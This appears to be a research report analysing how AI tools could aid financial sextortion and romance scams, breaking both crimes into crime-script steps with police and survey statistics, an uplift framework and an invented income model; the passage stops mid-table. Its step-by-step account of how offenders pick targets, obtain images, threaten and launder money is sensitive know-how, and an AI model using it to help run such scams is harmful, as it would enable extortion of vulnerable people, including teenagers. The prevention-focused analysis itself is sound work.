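# How AI changes each step of sextortion and romance scams

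## Sextortion, romance scams and the ideas used to analyse them

Sextortion is the crime of threatening to publish intimate images of someone unless they meet a demand for more images, sex or, in the cases considered here, money. A romance scam is a fraud in which the offender fakes a relationship to get money from the victim. Both crimes happen mostly on ordinary social media, dating apps and payment services, and both require the offender to pose as someone else for a while. Software that writes fluent messages and produces convincing pictures of people who do not exist could help with this. How much it helps, and at which steps, is harder to say and depends on how offenders managed without it.

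In a typical sextortion case, the offender uses a fake or hacked account to pose as an attractive person of about the victim's age, according to FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious payments. The offender asks for a nude picture, or offers to swap one, and then threatens to send it to the victim's friends and family unless the victim pays. Norway's National Criminal Investigation Service studied 1,891 victims from January 2023 to October 2024 and found that the threat came an average of 45 minutes after the first approach (*Financially motivated sexual extortion*). Victims who pay often face further demands.

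Some offenders use the same threat to get more sexual images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main American reporting line for such crimes, counts that as sextortion too. Its *A Voice for Families* (2026) includes demands for "money, more images or other content" in the definition. FinCEN separates the two by motive, which is either financial gain or sexual interest. The distinction matters in practice because an offender who wants images needs no payment account, so a bank has little chance of noticing him. It also affects how to read the statistics. For 2025, NCMEC gives more than 80,000 reports concerning sextortion, while NCMEC (2026) gives more than 50,000 for financial sextortion.

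Researchers sometimes also use "sextortion" for threats from a current or former partner, which are a different crime. *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse* examined New Zealand court records of 18 such offenders, 17 of them men. Revenge was a motive, and because the offenders knew their victims, they did not need a fake profile.

Some people send bulk emails claiming to hold a compromising video when they have none. These bluffs can be hard to tell from threats by people who do hold such material. *A web of deceit* (2024), by WeProtect Global Alliance, an international coalition against the sexual exploitation of children online, quotes one message as an example of extortion with AI-made images. The sender claims to have made a fake video of the recipient and demands $850 in Bitcoin. The quoted text contains no detail specific to the recipient, so it could just as well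 be a bluff. Anyone counting AI cases has to decide how to treat such reports.

A romance scam usually takes longer. The offender builds affection over weeks or months and then asks for money, traditionally to deal with a crisis such as a hospital bill. In romance-baiting, the offender instead persuades the victim to invest in a scheme that does not exist. Many people know this as "pig butchering", a phrase the criminals coined. INTERPOL's *Words matter* argues that the phrase should be dropped because it demeans victims and may deter them from coming forward.

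The lever is what makes the victim pay. In sextortion it is an intimate image, and in a romance scam it is a false crisis or investment. Some offenders combine them. NCIS found that extorters in the Ivory Coast often tell their victims about a seriously ill relative who needs hospital treatment, a story romance scammers also use. Likewise, a romance scammer can threaten a victim with an intimate picture sent during the fake courtship once the victim no longer sends money out of affection.

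### Who commits these crimes

Norwegian police traced about 30% of their cases to the Philippines, 16% to Nigeria and 8% to the Ivory Coast. They could not identify a country for about 40%. According to NCIS, most of the West African offenders work alone to supplement an income, while most of the Filipino ones belong to organised groups and live off the crime. The same offender or offenders in the Philippines had extorted 139 Norwegians. Children made up 30% of the victims of Nigerian offenders but 7% of the victims of Filipino offenders, probably because the Filipino offenders look for targets on dating services, which children rarely use.

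Online scammers in Nigeria are called Yahoo Boys. *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), by Frontline with the Associated Press, describes several whom reporters met in Lagos. One was Ayomide, a student in his early twenties who had learned from friends how to blackmail foreigners with his phone. His teenage victim in Canada said he had paid $500. Other beginners join a "Hustle Kingdom", a group of young men who live and work together under an experienced scammer who takes a cut of their earnings. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026) reports that more than 90% of Nigerian workers lack a stable, formal job, and that many scammers regard scamming as temporary, a way to get through university or into legitimate business.

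The sources disagree about how organised the offenders are. FinCEN says that in most cases they are individuals or small groups, while WeProtect Global Alliance, citing the European police agency Europol, describes teams inside organised criminal enterprises. The sources may disagree partly because they look at different parts of the crime. The person messaging the victim may work alone but often still depends on others, for example by buying hacked accounts from a stranger or using money mules, people who pass criminal proceeds through their own accounts. FinCEN reports that these mules typically keep about 20%. In one American case, prosecutors allege that a group with members in Delaware and the Ivory Coast took about $1.9 million from victims through payment apps alone.

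Scam compounds are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where workers, many of them trafficked there, run online scams. People mainly associate them with romance-baiting, but Frontline reports that the nonprofit International Justice Mission has traced reports of child sextortion to compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. That finding doesn't show what share of sextortion comes from the compounds.

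### Victims and harm

Of the Norwegian victims, 98% were male and 18% were children. They were aged 10 to 85, mostly between 14 and 30, and the police found nothing else they had in common except using social media. FinCEN also reports many adult victims and describes boys aged 14 to 17 as particularly vulnerable. Offenders mostly approached the few women in the Norwegian data differently, by claiming to have hacked them and stolen their pictures. WeProtect Global Alliance suggests that boys may swap sexual images to fit in with friends, and that fear of ridicule then keeps them quiet. Of the several hundred victims NCIS identified through sources other than police files, only about 5% had reported the crime.

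The money is often the smaller part of the harm. Norwegian victims paid about NOK 8 million in total, or little more than NOK 4,000 each. NCIS lists shame, isolation, sleeplessness, broken relationships and lost jobs among the effects, and in some cases self-harm and attempted suicide. Victims of romance scams can lose far more money, as well as a relationship they believed was real. In a statement published by INTERPOL, the criminologist Elisabeth Carter compares fraudsters' tactics to those of domestic abusers.

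Some victims of sextortion have killed themselves. American investigators reviewed 13,000 reports from October 2021 to March 2023 and found more than 20 suicides, which NCIS puts at about 0.15% of cases. (WeProtect Global Alliance dates the 20 deaths from October 2022, which looks like an error in the year.) FinCEN cites an NCMEC count of at least 36 teenage suicides since 2021. Frontline reports that by November 2026 the cybersecurity analyst Paul Raffile had counted more than 60 such deaths worldwide among victims under 18. Each count is a minimum because it includes only deaths that somebody connected to sextortion. The percentage is less reliable because most victims never report and those who do may be the worst affected.

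Frontline also cites American researchers who found that teenagers who had experienced sextortion were nine times more likely to attempt suicide. It is unclear how much of this difference sextortion causes, since teenagers already in distress may be easier to extort. Individual cases show how quickly the harm can happen. WeProtect Global Alliance describes a 17-year-old in Manitoba who died within three hours, so any safeguard that takes a day to work would have been too late for him.

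### What the AI tools do

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue any text it is given. It can write messages, translate them and stay in character while talking with many people at once. Connected to other software, it can work as an agent, carrying out a series of actions with little supervision. An image generator makes a picture from a written description or alters an existing photograph, so it can produce many pictures of a woman who does not exist, or a false nude of a person who does. Face-swapping software puts one person's face onto another's in a photograph, a recording or a live video call. Voice cloning imitates a particular person's speech from a recording. WeProtect Global Alliance says that offenders mainly use AI in sextortion to support a false identity and to fabricate the intimate image. NCIS also expects AI to improve offenders' language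 and fit it to each victim's age. Offenders in the Ivory Coast were already writing to Norwegians in Norwegian, at a level that suggested automated translation.

### Crime scripts

Working out where such a tool matters requires breaking the crime into steps. The usual method is the crime script, which the criminologist Derek Cornish adapted from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). People know how to behave in a restaurant because they have a rough script for it: enter, wait for a table, get the menu, order, eat, get the bill, pay, leave. Each step makes the next one possible. A crime script likewise describes an offence as an ordered set of steps, with the choices open to the offender at each. One of Cornish's examples is a subway mugging, which begins with preparations outside the station and ends only when the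 robber has got away.

An offender can usually complete a scene in more than one way. Cornish points out that a restaurant is arranged to help its customers, whereas an offender works in hostile surroundings with a victim who never agreed to take part. Obstacles are normal, and experienced offenders learn alternatives. In an example from NCIS, when a payment fails on one service, the extorter tries others until the money arrives or the victim blocks him.

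A track is a particular route through the whole script. A fast-food restaurant has its own track, since the customer pays before eating and nobody waits for a table. Sextortion has one track in which the victim sends a real image and another in which the offender fakes one from an ordinary photograph. In the faked-image track, the offender can skip the coaxing, and a warning never to send nude pictures offers no protection. Switching from one payment service to another changes a single action, not the track.

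Analysts partly choose where one track ends and the next begins. Cornish advised working upwards from specific cases and grouping them by what matters for prevention, but he warned that the groupings would still be tentative because techniques change. Researchers also differ on the number of scenes, with some using eight and others cutting the list to four. In *Rewriting the Script*, Ekblom and Gill (2015) called the foundations of the crime script concept unclear and too narrow for what researchers now do with it.

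I think these objections leave the main practical use intact.

A standard list of scenes shows where evidence is missing. Cornish noticed that police knew a good deal about how thieves disguise stolen cars, knowledge that helps detection, but had collected less about how they steal them. The evidence on sextortion has a similar bias because much of it comes from victims, who see the chat and the threat but rarely the preparation or what happens to the money.

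### Situational prevention

Each step in a script is also a point where the crime can be interrupted. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understand the crime from beginning to end* lists Cornish's steps for joyriding with a countermeasure beside each: controls on the sale of duplicate keys at the preparation stage, barriers at the car park, an immobiliser in the car, and a tracking system for after it is taken. This is situational prevention, reducing crime by changing the setting so that an offence takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. It takes the offender's motive as given and does not depend on finding him first.

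The low risk of punishment is a considerable attraction for offenders. FinCEN reports that Homeland Security Investigations, an American federal agency, received 8,483 tips related to sextortion between October 2021 and July 2025, which led to 232 arrests and 16 convictions. Convictions lag because prosecutions take time, but the gap between tips and convictions is very wide. In *How Cyber Sleuths Tracked a Nigerian Scammer to His Doorstep* (Cox, 2026), the anti-scam campaigner Erin West, who helped trace one extorter to his village near Lagos, says men like him are not really afraid of arrest.

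Situational prevention has five aims. A shop can pursue all of them against shoplifting with measures from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*. Electronic tags increase the effort of getting goods past the door. A second clerk raises the risk of being noticed. Ink tags reduce the reward by ruining a stolen garment. Efficient queues and polite service reduce provocations, and a "Shoplifting is stealing" sign removes an excuse.

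Provocations and excuses affect the wish to offend. Their place in the scheme partly reflects an objection by the psychologist Richard Wortley, who argued that situations can prompt or pressure people who had no plan to commit a crime, as well as offer opportunities. In response, Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, expanded an earlier list of 16 techniques to 25, but maintained that Wortley's account does not fit most offending. It fits sextortion for money rather badly, because someone who buys hacked accounts to blackmail strangers already has a motive. Effort, risk and reward should therefore matter most. Excuses may still play a part, as when Ayomide told Frontline, "I do feel bad. But as a man, you have to make money."

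Offenders who meet an obstacle may switch to another method, tool, place or target, which criminologists call displacement. For example, several payment services have restricted transfers to Nigeria, and NCIS found offenders getting past the restrictions with accounts linked to other countries. A measure can still be worth having if getting around it is slow or expensive, or forces the offender to share the proceeds.

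## Breaking each crime into steps

Researchers have modelled the romance scam at least ten times, with between a few and 16 steps. In *Love as Bait*, Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025) compared those ten models and built one script from 50 studies. Sextortion for money has had less attention. In *Seksuel afpresning på digitale platforme*, a master's thesis written at Aalborg University in cooperation with the Danish police, Rasmussen and Poulsen (2026) searched the literature and found no full crime script for it. Comparing the two crimes step by step therefore requires combining partial descriptions of sextortion.

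### How to build a script

An analyst begins by choosing one track, the narrowest category on a scale by Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan that starts with broad categories such as fraud and narrows through romance scams. A track specifies details such as the platform and the type of victim, whereas fraud in general is too broad to suggest a countermeasure. Rasmussen and Poulsen studied only sextortion that took place wholly online and combined a threat to share intimate material with a demand for money. They started with 340 police files and dropped six that did not fit, such as cases in which the offender threatened to find and attack the victim but never threatened to share an image.

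The cases also have to be similar enough to compare. The Danish files came from about eleven weeks between December 2025 and February 2026, when police case handlers were making a special effort to collect the same details in every case. Most were reports to the police, and 23 of the original 340 were notifications from NCMEC, which passes on suspected cases from platforms. Rasmussen and Poulsen waited at least a month before reading each report, because handlers kept adding to the files. The cases are easier to compare because they come from a short period, but for the same reason they can't be used to study how methods change over time.

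Coding means answering the same list of questions about each file, such as where the contact began and how the offender wanted the money. Rasmussen and Poulsen took most of their questions from earlier research, then read five randomly chosen files to see which questions they could answer from the material. They could copy some answers straight from the file, but others needed a rule. For example, they recorded the tactic of exaggerating the consequences only when the offender explicitly predicted extreme damage to the victim's life, not when he merely hinted at it. When they noticed a pattern that their list didn't cover, they added a code and went back over the files they had already read.

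They sat together while coding to discuss doubtful cases. This helps with consistency but leaves no way to measure how often two people would reach the same answer on their own. In *A crime script perspective on mapping the entry, continuation, and exit pathways*, Abubakari, Lazarus and Oseh-Ovarah (2026) had two authors code their material on Ghanaian romance scammers separately before comparing results, which is better practice if there is time.

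When a case file doesn't mention a tactic, the offender may not have used it, or the victim may not have kept the messages. In 117 of the 334 Danish cases, the files showed none of the pressure tactics on the list, and Rasmussen and Poulsen marked these "unknown" rather than "absent". When they sorted cases into groups, they treated two cases as alike if both contained a tactic, but not if both lacked it. Otherwise, the cases with the least information could have looked like a distinct type of crime.

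The analyst then puts the actions in order, mostly by asking what each one makes possible. Some actions have no fixed place in that order. For example, romance scammers research their targets both while choosing them and while making contact, so Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan drew the research as an activity running alongside those two scenes.

The script also needs to show where the scammer repeats earlier steps. When a romance scam victim starts to doubt a request for money, the scammer often shows more affection before asking again. A straight-line script would show trust-building only once, although the scammer may do it many times, and would show a refused payment as the end of the crime.

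Finally, the analyst records the time, skill and tools that each step requires. Published scripts are weakest on these details. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan give durations for whole scams but not for single scenes, and the Danish study did not measure the time from first contact to demand. The analyst should record time and skill separately because a tool can change one without the other. Automatic translation, for example, may slow a conversation but let an offender hold it in a language he doesn't know.

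### The romance scam in nine scenes

Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan searched two scholarly databases in November 2024 and got 230 results after removing duplicates. They added 14 works from reference lists and Google Scholar, read 102 in full, and kept 50 that described in detail what scammers do. They drew a provisional list of scenes from the ten existing models, then coded all 50 studies and added scenes and actions that those models lacked.

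The script has nine scenes. The scammer prepares a false identity, selects targets, makes contact, moves the conversation to a private channel and builds trust. In the "sting", the scammer asks for money, and in the "payout", the victim sends it. A "squeeze" may follow when the victim refuses to pay more or has nothing left. In the "aftermath", the scammer tries to defraud the same person again, for instance by posing as someone who can recover the lost money.

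Few of the actions in these scenes occur in every case. Almost every scammer creates a persona and a profile, but some never join a group or go through training. Some work from a written playbook. Some choose targets for their wealth or because they are widowed or divorced, while others send the same message to large numbers of people. An analyst can expect any single case to include only part of the script.

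The script has several loops besides the return to affection after a refusal. Scammers adjust the persona as they learn more about the victim, so preparation continues during the conversation. After the scam seems to be over, a scammer may confess, claim to have fallen in love for real, and start asking for money again. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan thought that returning to earlier steps like this set romance scams apart from most other frauds.

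The scammers in Rasmussen and Poulsen's script coerce victims in several ways, including sextortion with pictures from the fake courtship, threats against the victim's family, and blackmail of victims who have unwittingly helped to launder money. Earlier researchers disagreed about how much sextortion matters in romance scams. One found no evidence of it and left it out, while another gave it a central place. It probably occurs in a minority of these scams. Rasmussen and Poulsen cite a study by Cassandra Cross and colleagues in which sextortion featured in about 7.8% of self-reported romance frauds.

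Nobody has yet tested the nine-scene script against court files or interviews designed for the purpose. Most of the 50 studies come from the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. None covered scams aimed at gay, bisexual or transgender people, although press reports suggest these groups may be particularly exposed to romance scams combined with sextortion.

### What the sextortion studies found

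The closest thing to a complete sextortion script covers offenders with a different motive. In *Minor-focused sextortion by adult strangers*, O'Malley, Holt and colleagues (2023) used news reports and court documents to study adults who extorted children they did not know. They found five stages: preparation, entry, instrumental actions, commission and exit. As Rasmussen and Poulsen summarize it, these offenders first create false profiles and hide their identity, then choose and contact children, obtain images and personal information, make threats, and store, distribute or reuse the material.

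Only the early stages carry over well to sextortion for money. Offenders in this study mostly wanted the child to produce more sexual images, so the script needs no steps for collecting payment or laundering the proceeds. They also have a reason to keep a victim for a long time, whereas an offender who wants money can collect it and move on, and has little use for weeks of grooming if a quick approach works.

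The largest study of sextortion by organised offenders who want money uses reports to Scam Survivors, an online support forum. In *Online sextortion*, Edwards and Hollely (2023) downloaded more than 41,000 posts and extracted 23,705 completed questionnaires, submitted between 2013 and mid-2023. Most answers were free text, so the researchers had to standardise spellings and phrasings before counting the answers. The number of usable answers per question ranged from 394 to 22,652.

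The tactics varied little. Offenders usually posed as young women. Their average stated age was 23, and 88% of the names whose gender the researchers could infer were female. The offender made the first approach in 81% of the reports that covered this. Typically, the offender met the victim on Facebook, moved the conversation to Skype, recorded a sexual video call and demanded payment through Western Union. The median demand was $700.

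Edwards and Hollely also looked at just the 517 reports from the start of 2022 onwards. Instagram had replaced Facebook as the most common meeting place. Skype accounted for 16% of the follow-on conversations, compared with 63% in the full set, and Western Union for 26% of payments, compared with 74%. The offender still usually posed as a woman in her early twenties, and the median demand was $800. The order of the steps changed much less than the services offenders used, which is a good reason to organise an analysis by step rather than by platform. The recent sample is small, though, because by 2023 the forum was receiving only about 20 reports a month, down from more than 400 at its peak.

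The Danish study uses police files and is more current. Almost all victims (98%) were male, and about a quarter were under 18. Contact began on social media in 130 cases and on dating services in 111. Offenders usually obtained the image by persuading the victim to send it in a chat (59%) or to undress on a video call (22%), while 7% of cases involved manipulated images. Many offenders then moved the conversation to Telegram or WhatsApp, but 81 files contained no sign of a second platform, so the crime doesn't require moving to a private channel.

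Once they had an image, offenders most often threatened to send it to family or friends, as they did in 269 of the 334 cases. Their most common pressure tactic was to insist on constant, rapid replies. Victims paid in 30% of cases and did not pay in 61%, with the rest unknown. Those who paid lost a median of DKK 3,000 (about €400), with losses ranging from DKK 200 to DKK 115,000.

The conversations were mainly in English in 81% of cases and in Danish in 15%. Most of these offenders therefore did not need Danish, and better translation would have added little to the cases that succeeded. Any gain from translation would come from people who ignored a stranger writing in English but would have answered a message in good Danish. The files cover only victims, so they cannot be used to count these people.

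Rasmussen and Poulsen also tried to find the tracks within sextortion statistically. Only 166 files contained enough information. A clustering program sorted these into three groups by the similarity of their coded answers:

- In 16 cases, offenders wrote in Danish on social media, mostly to children, and usually obtained the image on a video call.
- In 76 cases, they wrote mostly in English to young adults, whom they usually met on dating services, and moved the conversation to a messaging app.
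- In 74 cases, they wrote mostly in English to teenagers and young adults, usually began on social media, obtained the image in a chat and often asked for gift cards.

These three groups overlap heavily. They averaged about 0.15 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, where a high score means that cases resemble their own group much more than any other. Under a second method, two groups fit best, and one of them contained 151 of the 166 cases.

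That is weak evidence by itself, but the groups partly match a separate Danish police analysis of 1,181 cases, which sorted offenders by suspected country. The police linked Danish-language extortion of children to the Ivory Coast and the dating-service pattern to the Philippines. The third group looked somewhat like the Nigerian cases. Both analyses rely on Danish police files, so they are not fully independent. Norwegian police also found that Filipino offenders favoured dating services, which makes at least the dating-service pattern more believable. The police could not suggest a country in 56.6% of the Danish cases.

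### What offenders describe

Abubakari and colleagues studied romance scams from the scammers' side. They interviewed 15 men in Ghana, aged 19 to 36, who each had at least three years' experience. Ten were still active. They also examined eight American court cases with links to Ghana. They used a shorter script with four phases: preparation, pre-activity, activity and post-activity.

In their account, preparation begins well before anyone creates a profile. A man who wants to start scamming justifies it to himself, usually by the lack of work and the need to support his family, and then tells a friend or relative who already does it. He may run errands and answer messages for established scammers in return for training. One man's brother bought him a laptop and taught him. Another recalled that his mentor made a first profile for him and then asked him to make a second by himself.

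A scammer needs only a phone, internet access and accounts, but it takes time to learn which persona attracts replies, whom to approach and how to keep a relationship going. One interviewee used random pictures without success before he settled on posing as an American general. Beginners consult a mentor when a victim raises a difficulty they can't handle. AI could therefore replace some of the beginner's labour by writing messages, and some of the mentor's by giving good advice.

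Most of the interviewees worked in groups, with different people handling parts of the same persona, though victims believe they are talking to one person. The interviewees considered working alone less profitable. The Norwegian police, by contrast, describe most West African sextorters as working alone. Sextortion may need fewer people because one person can manage a conversation of less than an hour much more easily than a courtship of several months.

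The study also shows what happens after the victim pays. Offenders use contacts abroad to collect money, and some set up sham companies. A graduate student in West Virginia passed on $152,000 from victims through several American accounts. A romance scam victim moved nearly $290,000 through her accounts without realising where it came from, and her bank charged her about $219,000 for the losses it couldn't recover.

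Successful scammers often recruit younger men, take a share of their earnings and invest in shops or property. Scammers who had stopped gave reasons such as a friend's arrest, religious guilt and falling returns. The last reason suggests that making the crime less profitable can lead some offenders to quit, not just to change methods.

### Both crimes in the same nine steps

Both crimes fit one sequence after two changes to Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan's scenes. First, the sting is split into the lever and the demand, because in sextortion, obtaining an intimate image and threatening the victim with it are separate acts, and different tools could help with each. Second, the squeeze is dropped as a separate step, because a romance scammer who turns to sextortion returns to the lever, this time with an image instead of a story, and then repeats the demand and the payment.

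The table shows the usual form of each step. Researchers have measured very few of the durations, so entries without a figure are estimates based on the actions they describe.

| Step | Sextortion for money | Time and labour | Romance scam | Time and labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Create or buy a profile, usually of a young woman | Done once and reused; one person, sometimes with a seller of accounts | Learn the work, create a persona and backstory; for romance-baiting, set up a fake investment app | Training may be long, but its results are reusable; mentor and apprentice |
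| Target selection | Look for young men on social media or dating services | Very little per target | Approach people in bulk, or look for signs of wealth or loneliness | Little in bulk; more if the scammer researches each person |
| First contact | Send a request or a short message | Seconds or minutes; many attempts fail | Send a greeting or compliment | Seconds or minutes; apprentices can do it |
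| Move to a private channel | Switch to a messaging or video app, or skip this step | Minutes | Switch to a messaging app or email in almost every case | A brief request, often after some conversation |
| Trust-building | Flirt until the victim is willing to share an image | Minutes or hours; one person's close attention | Keep up regular contact, affection and plans for a future together | Usually months; several people may share one persona |
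| Lever | Obtain a real image or fake one; find the victim's contacts | Minutes | Present a crisis or an investment that fits the earlier story | Short for a simple crisis; longer if accomplices play doctors or lawyers |
| Demand | Threaten to share the image and insist on quick replies | Starts 45 minutes after first approach on average in Norway; some cases last over a year | Ask for a small sum, then larger ones | Repeated over weeks or months, with returns to trust-building |
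| Payment | Direct the victim to a transfer service, gift card or cryptocurrency | Minutes or hours; often needs a money mule | Use similar services, as well as bank transfers | Repeated; often needs mules or contacts abroad |
| Aftermath | Demand more, share the image or drop the victim | From no work at all to months of further threats | Restart the romance, offer to recover the money, sell the victim's details or turn to blackmail | Varies widely; a new scammer may take over |

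### Why minutes and months matter

In the Norwegian sextortion cases, the threat came within 45 minutes of the first approach. Romance scams can finish within days, but most last several months, and Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found one study of scams that lasted up to eight years. This difference limits how much time an AI tool could save at each step.

AI could save far more trust-building labour per victim in romance scams than in sextortion. Suppose a romance scammer spends 20 minutes a day on one victim for three months, or 30 hours in total. A program that took over half the conversation would save 15 hours, compared with about 22 minutes in sextortion. Nobody has measured the daily time, so 20 minutes is an assumption, but the conclusion would hold even if that figure were far off.

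Sextorters make up for short conversations by having many of them. If each conversation takes 45 minutes and 30% of victims pay, as in the Danish files, the offender needs two and a half hours of conversation for every victim who pays. That excludes time spent on people who never answered or who stopped before sending an image. An offender might therefore gain more from holding many conversations at once, or from quickly finding the people who will respond, than from shortening any one conversation.

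The length of a scam is also different from the number of hours the offender spends on it. A three-month courtship contains long gaps, and the Ghanaian scammers typically dealt with several victims at a time. A program that writes every message could cut the offender's hours to almost nothing without making the victim fall in love any sooner. The same group could then run more scams, but each might still take months, so friends, relatives and bank staff would have as long as before to notice that something was wrong.

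An offender can use one profile on hundreds of people, so an image generator that saves an hour of searching for photographs during preparation may save only seconds per target. The saving could still matter if platforms delete profiles quickly and offenders constantly need new ones.

### What each source leaves out

Victims rarely see the preparation or the laundering, and how much researchers learn from them about the conversation varies by source. The Danish police files mostly documented the extortion, so Rasmussen and Poulsen could seldom tell whom the offender had pretended to be or how he had persuaded the victim to share an image. Scam Survivors asked for the offender's supposed name and age, so Edwards and Hollely could describe the persona in detail. A step may be missing from a script only because nobody asked victims about it.

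Victims also cannot check much of what they report. The name on a payment request might belong to the offender or a money mule, or it might be made up. In the forum data, 42% of payees had male names and 38% had female names, although the personas were overwhelmingly female. This fits men posing as women, but intermediaries could produce the same pattern.

Victims who report to the police are not typical either. Rasmussen and Poulsen cite a survey of 222 male victims in which 28% had gone to the police, and those who had paid were more likely to do so. Police files should therefore overstate the share of victims who pay. Yet about 41% of male victims in survey research had paid, compared with 30% in the Danish police files, or about 33% excluding cases with an unknown outcome. The surveys may have attracted people who were more seriously harmed, or payment rates may differ between countries.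 For now, roughly 30% to 40% is a reasonable working estimate for victims who come to researchers' attention, and the rate among other victims is unknown.

The 23,705 reports to Scam Survivors are a poor guide to the extortion of teenage boys. The site warned that it would not help anyone who had knowingly engaged in sexual talk with a minor, and Edwards and Hollely thought this might also discourage victims under 18. The reports also can't show which tactics work best, because the questionnaire didn't ask whether victims had paid, and it included people who recognised the scam before they had shared anything.

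Court cases over-represent offenders whom the police can catch. In 2022, O'Malley and Holt studied 152 sextortion cases from court documents and news reports. Only 11% involved offenders working across borders for money, while 53% involved offenders seeking sexual images from children. In 2025, 88% of sextortion reports to the Danish police concerned money. Some of this gap reflects the recent growth of sextortion for money, but O'Malley and Holt also warned that cross-border offenders are hard to identify. Danish police have closed 79% of the sextortion reports received since 2019, so most cases never reach a court.

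Court files contain a great deal about payment, the end of the script, but very little about how scammers build trust. Five of the eight American cases in the Ghanaian study included a charge of conspiring to launder money. The people who move the proceeds often live in the victim's country and hold accounts in their own names, which makes them easier to find than whoever wrote the messages.

None of the ten older romance scam models had any direct input from offenders, and only a few of the 50 studies in the later review did. Interviews like those in Ghana provide some of that input, but they have their own bias. Abubakari and colleagues reached many active scammers through three leaders of scamming networks, and men whom a network leader introduces will naturally describe a crime that depends on networks. The researchers recruited others independently to reduce this bias, but scammers who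 work alone are harder to find and may be more common than the study suggests.

It is hard to tell from any of these sources which tools an offender used. Fluent Danish in a chat could come from a Danish speaker, an ordinary translation program or a language model, and Rasmussen and Poulsen caution against using it to infer an offender's language skills or location. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found reports of chatbots and face-swapped video calls in romance scams but little systematic evidence about how often scammers use them. They suggest studying interrogation records and police case files, which might include offenders' statements or evidence from their devices about things the victim could not see.

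## Deciding whether AI has made a step easier

Judging how much AI helped a scammer requires an estimate of how he would have done without it. If the police seize a phone and find that its owner wrote every threat with a language model, that proves he used AI, but he might have earned just as much by copying a friend's messages.

Uplift is the change AI makes to an offender's speed, scale, success rate, costs or required skill, compared with using the tools available without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar measure, marginal risk, for AI models that anyone can download. Marginal risk is how much such a model increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond the risk from existing technology, such as web search, or from models that a company keeps on its own servers.

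Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people who would carry it out, describes how much of it already happens, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states any assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps, including ones on phishing, voice-cloning scams and faked intimate images, and found six incomplete. Those six studies may still be right, but on their own they don't show that open models made the crimes worse.

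Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for faked intimate images. People with photo-editing skills could already make them, and by 2020 one automated service had produced more than 100,000. Open image models then made it much easier for non-experts to fake a picture of a specific person. But this may add little to sextortion as a whole. In Norway, NCIS found that more than 90% of victims had sent genuine pictures of themselves, so most offenders didn't need a fake.

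### What offenders can do without AI

The baseline for both crimes includes stolen photographs, shared scripts, machine translation and cheap labour. NCIS cites research by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn in which many sextortion cases had almost identical wording and the same profile pictures. Some guides to sextortion are sold online, and others are free. Rasmussen and Poulsen describe a BBC report from a poor district of Lagos, where scammers worked in something like a call centre and swapped fake profiles, scripts and victims' contact details. One said he wrote to many victims every day.

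The right baseline also depends on the offender. Nigerian offenders who write to Canadians in English gain nothing from better translation. Offenders in the Ivory Coast who write in Norwegian might gain a lot, although they already invent Norwegian names, schools and jobs for their profiles. A scam compound boss who pays his workers almost nothing saves little in wages by replacing them with software, but he might save on guards and housing.

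Ordinary translation programs are a form of AI, but this report counts them as part of the baseline because offenders had them before they had language models that could hold a conversation.

Each of the five parts of uplift needs its own measurement. Speed is the time a task takes, and scale is the number of people an offender can deal with in a given period. The success rate is the share of people who go on to the next step. Cost is what the offender spends, and skill is what he has to know to start. A chatbot might let him hold ten conversations at once but lose more people in each, which would raise scale and lower the success rate. AI can also lower the success rate indirectly. NCIS suggests victims may feel less pressure to pay once everybody knows intimate pictures are easy to fake.

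### Four kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence of uplift is a demonstration that a model can do a task, such as flirting in good Danish. Current models write so well that an analyst learns very little from this. It doesn't compare the model with a copied script or show that any offender wants the tool. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from biology, where researchers showed that open language models could provide accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was already on the internet. A failed demonstration is also weak evidence that AI doesn't help, since an offender can try another model.

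A controlled comparison is better. Researchers give the same task to people with AI and people without it, or have a model and a human do the same job, and measure the difference. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies on biological attacks, which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the necessary information compared with the internet alone. Those results may not hold for newer models, but they show how a comparison group can reveal that an impressive demonstration overstates how much AI helps. For romance scams, the closest equivalent is a seven-day experiment that compared people's trust in human and AI chat partners.

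A comparison can measure how much AI helps at one step, under the experiment's conditions. Volunteers may behave differently from victims whose savings are at stake. The result also depends on who the model is compared with, because a model that outperforms a novice might still do worse than a scammer with three years' practice.

The next kind of evidence shows that offenders use the tool. It can come from a seized device, an interview or an AI company's records of a banned account. If offenders keep paying for a tool, it probably helps them somehow, but it may only have replaced an ordinary translation program without affecting the number of victims. A victim's suspicion that he was talking to a machine is much weaker evidence of use, because he might be wrong and the most convincing AI would not arouse suspicion.

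Evidence that AI leads to more victims or larger losses is the strongest and the hardest to get. It requires a believable estimate of how many victims there would have been without AI, perhaps from similar offenders who lacked the tool, or from the same offenders before and after they lost access to it. Even this evidence may not show which step the tool changed, so an analyst deciding where to intervene still needs the comparisons at individual steps.

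### From a faster step to a higher income

An offender's income per hour depends on every step he has to carry out:

Income per hour = expected income per contact ÷ sum over all steps of (share of contacts reaching the step × time spent there)

A contact is anyone who receives a first message. Time means the minutes of attention the offender himself spends, so if he holds three chats at once, a 30-minute chat counts as about ten minutes.

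In this invented example, an offender spends one minute on each of 1,000 messages and gets 100 replies. He chats with each person who replies for 30 minutes, and 20 of them send an image. He spends 60 minutes threatening each of those 20, and six pay $200 each. He therefore earns an average of $1.20 per message and spends 1 + (0.1 × 30) + (0.02 × 60) = 5.2 minutes, or about $13.80 an hour.

The table changes one number at a time.

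| Change to the invented example | Hours worked | Total income | Income per hour | Gain |
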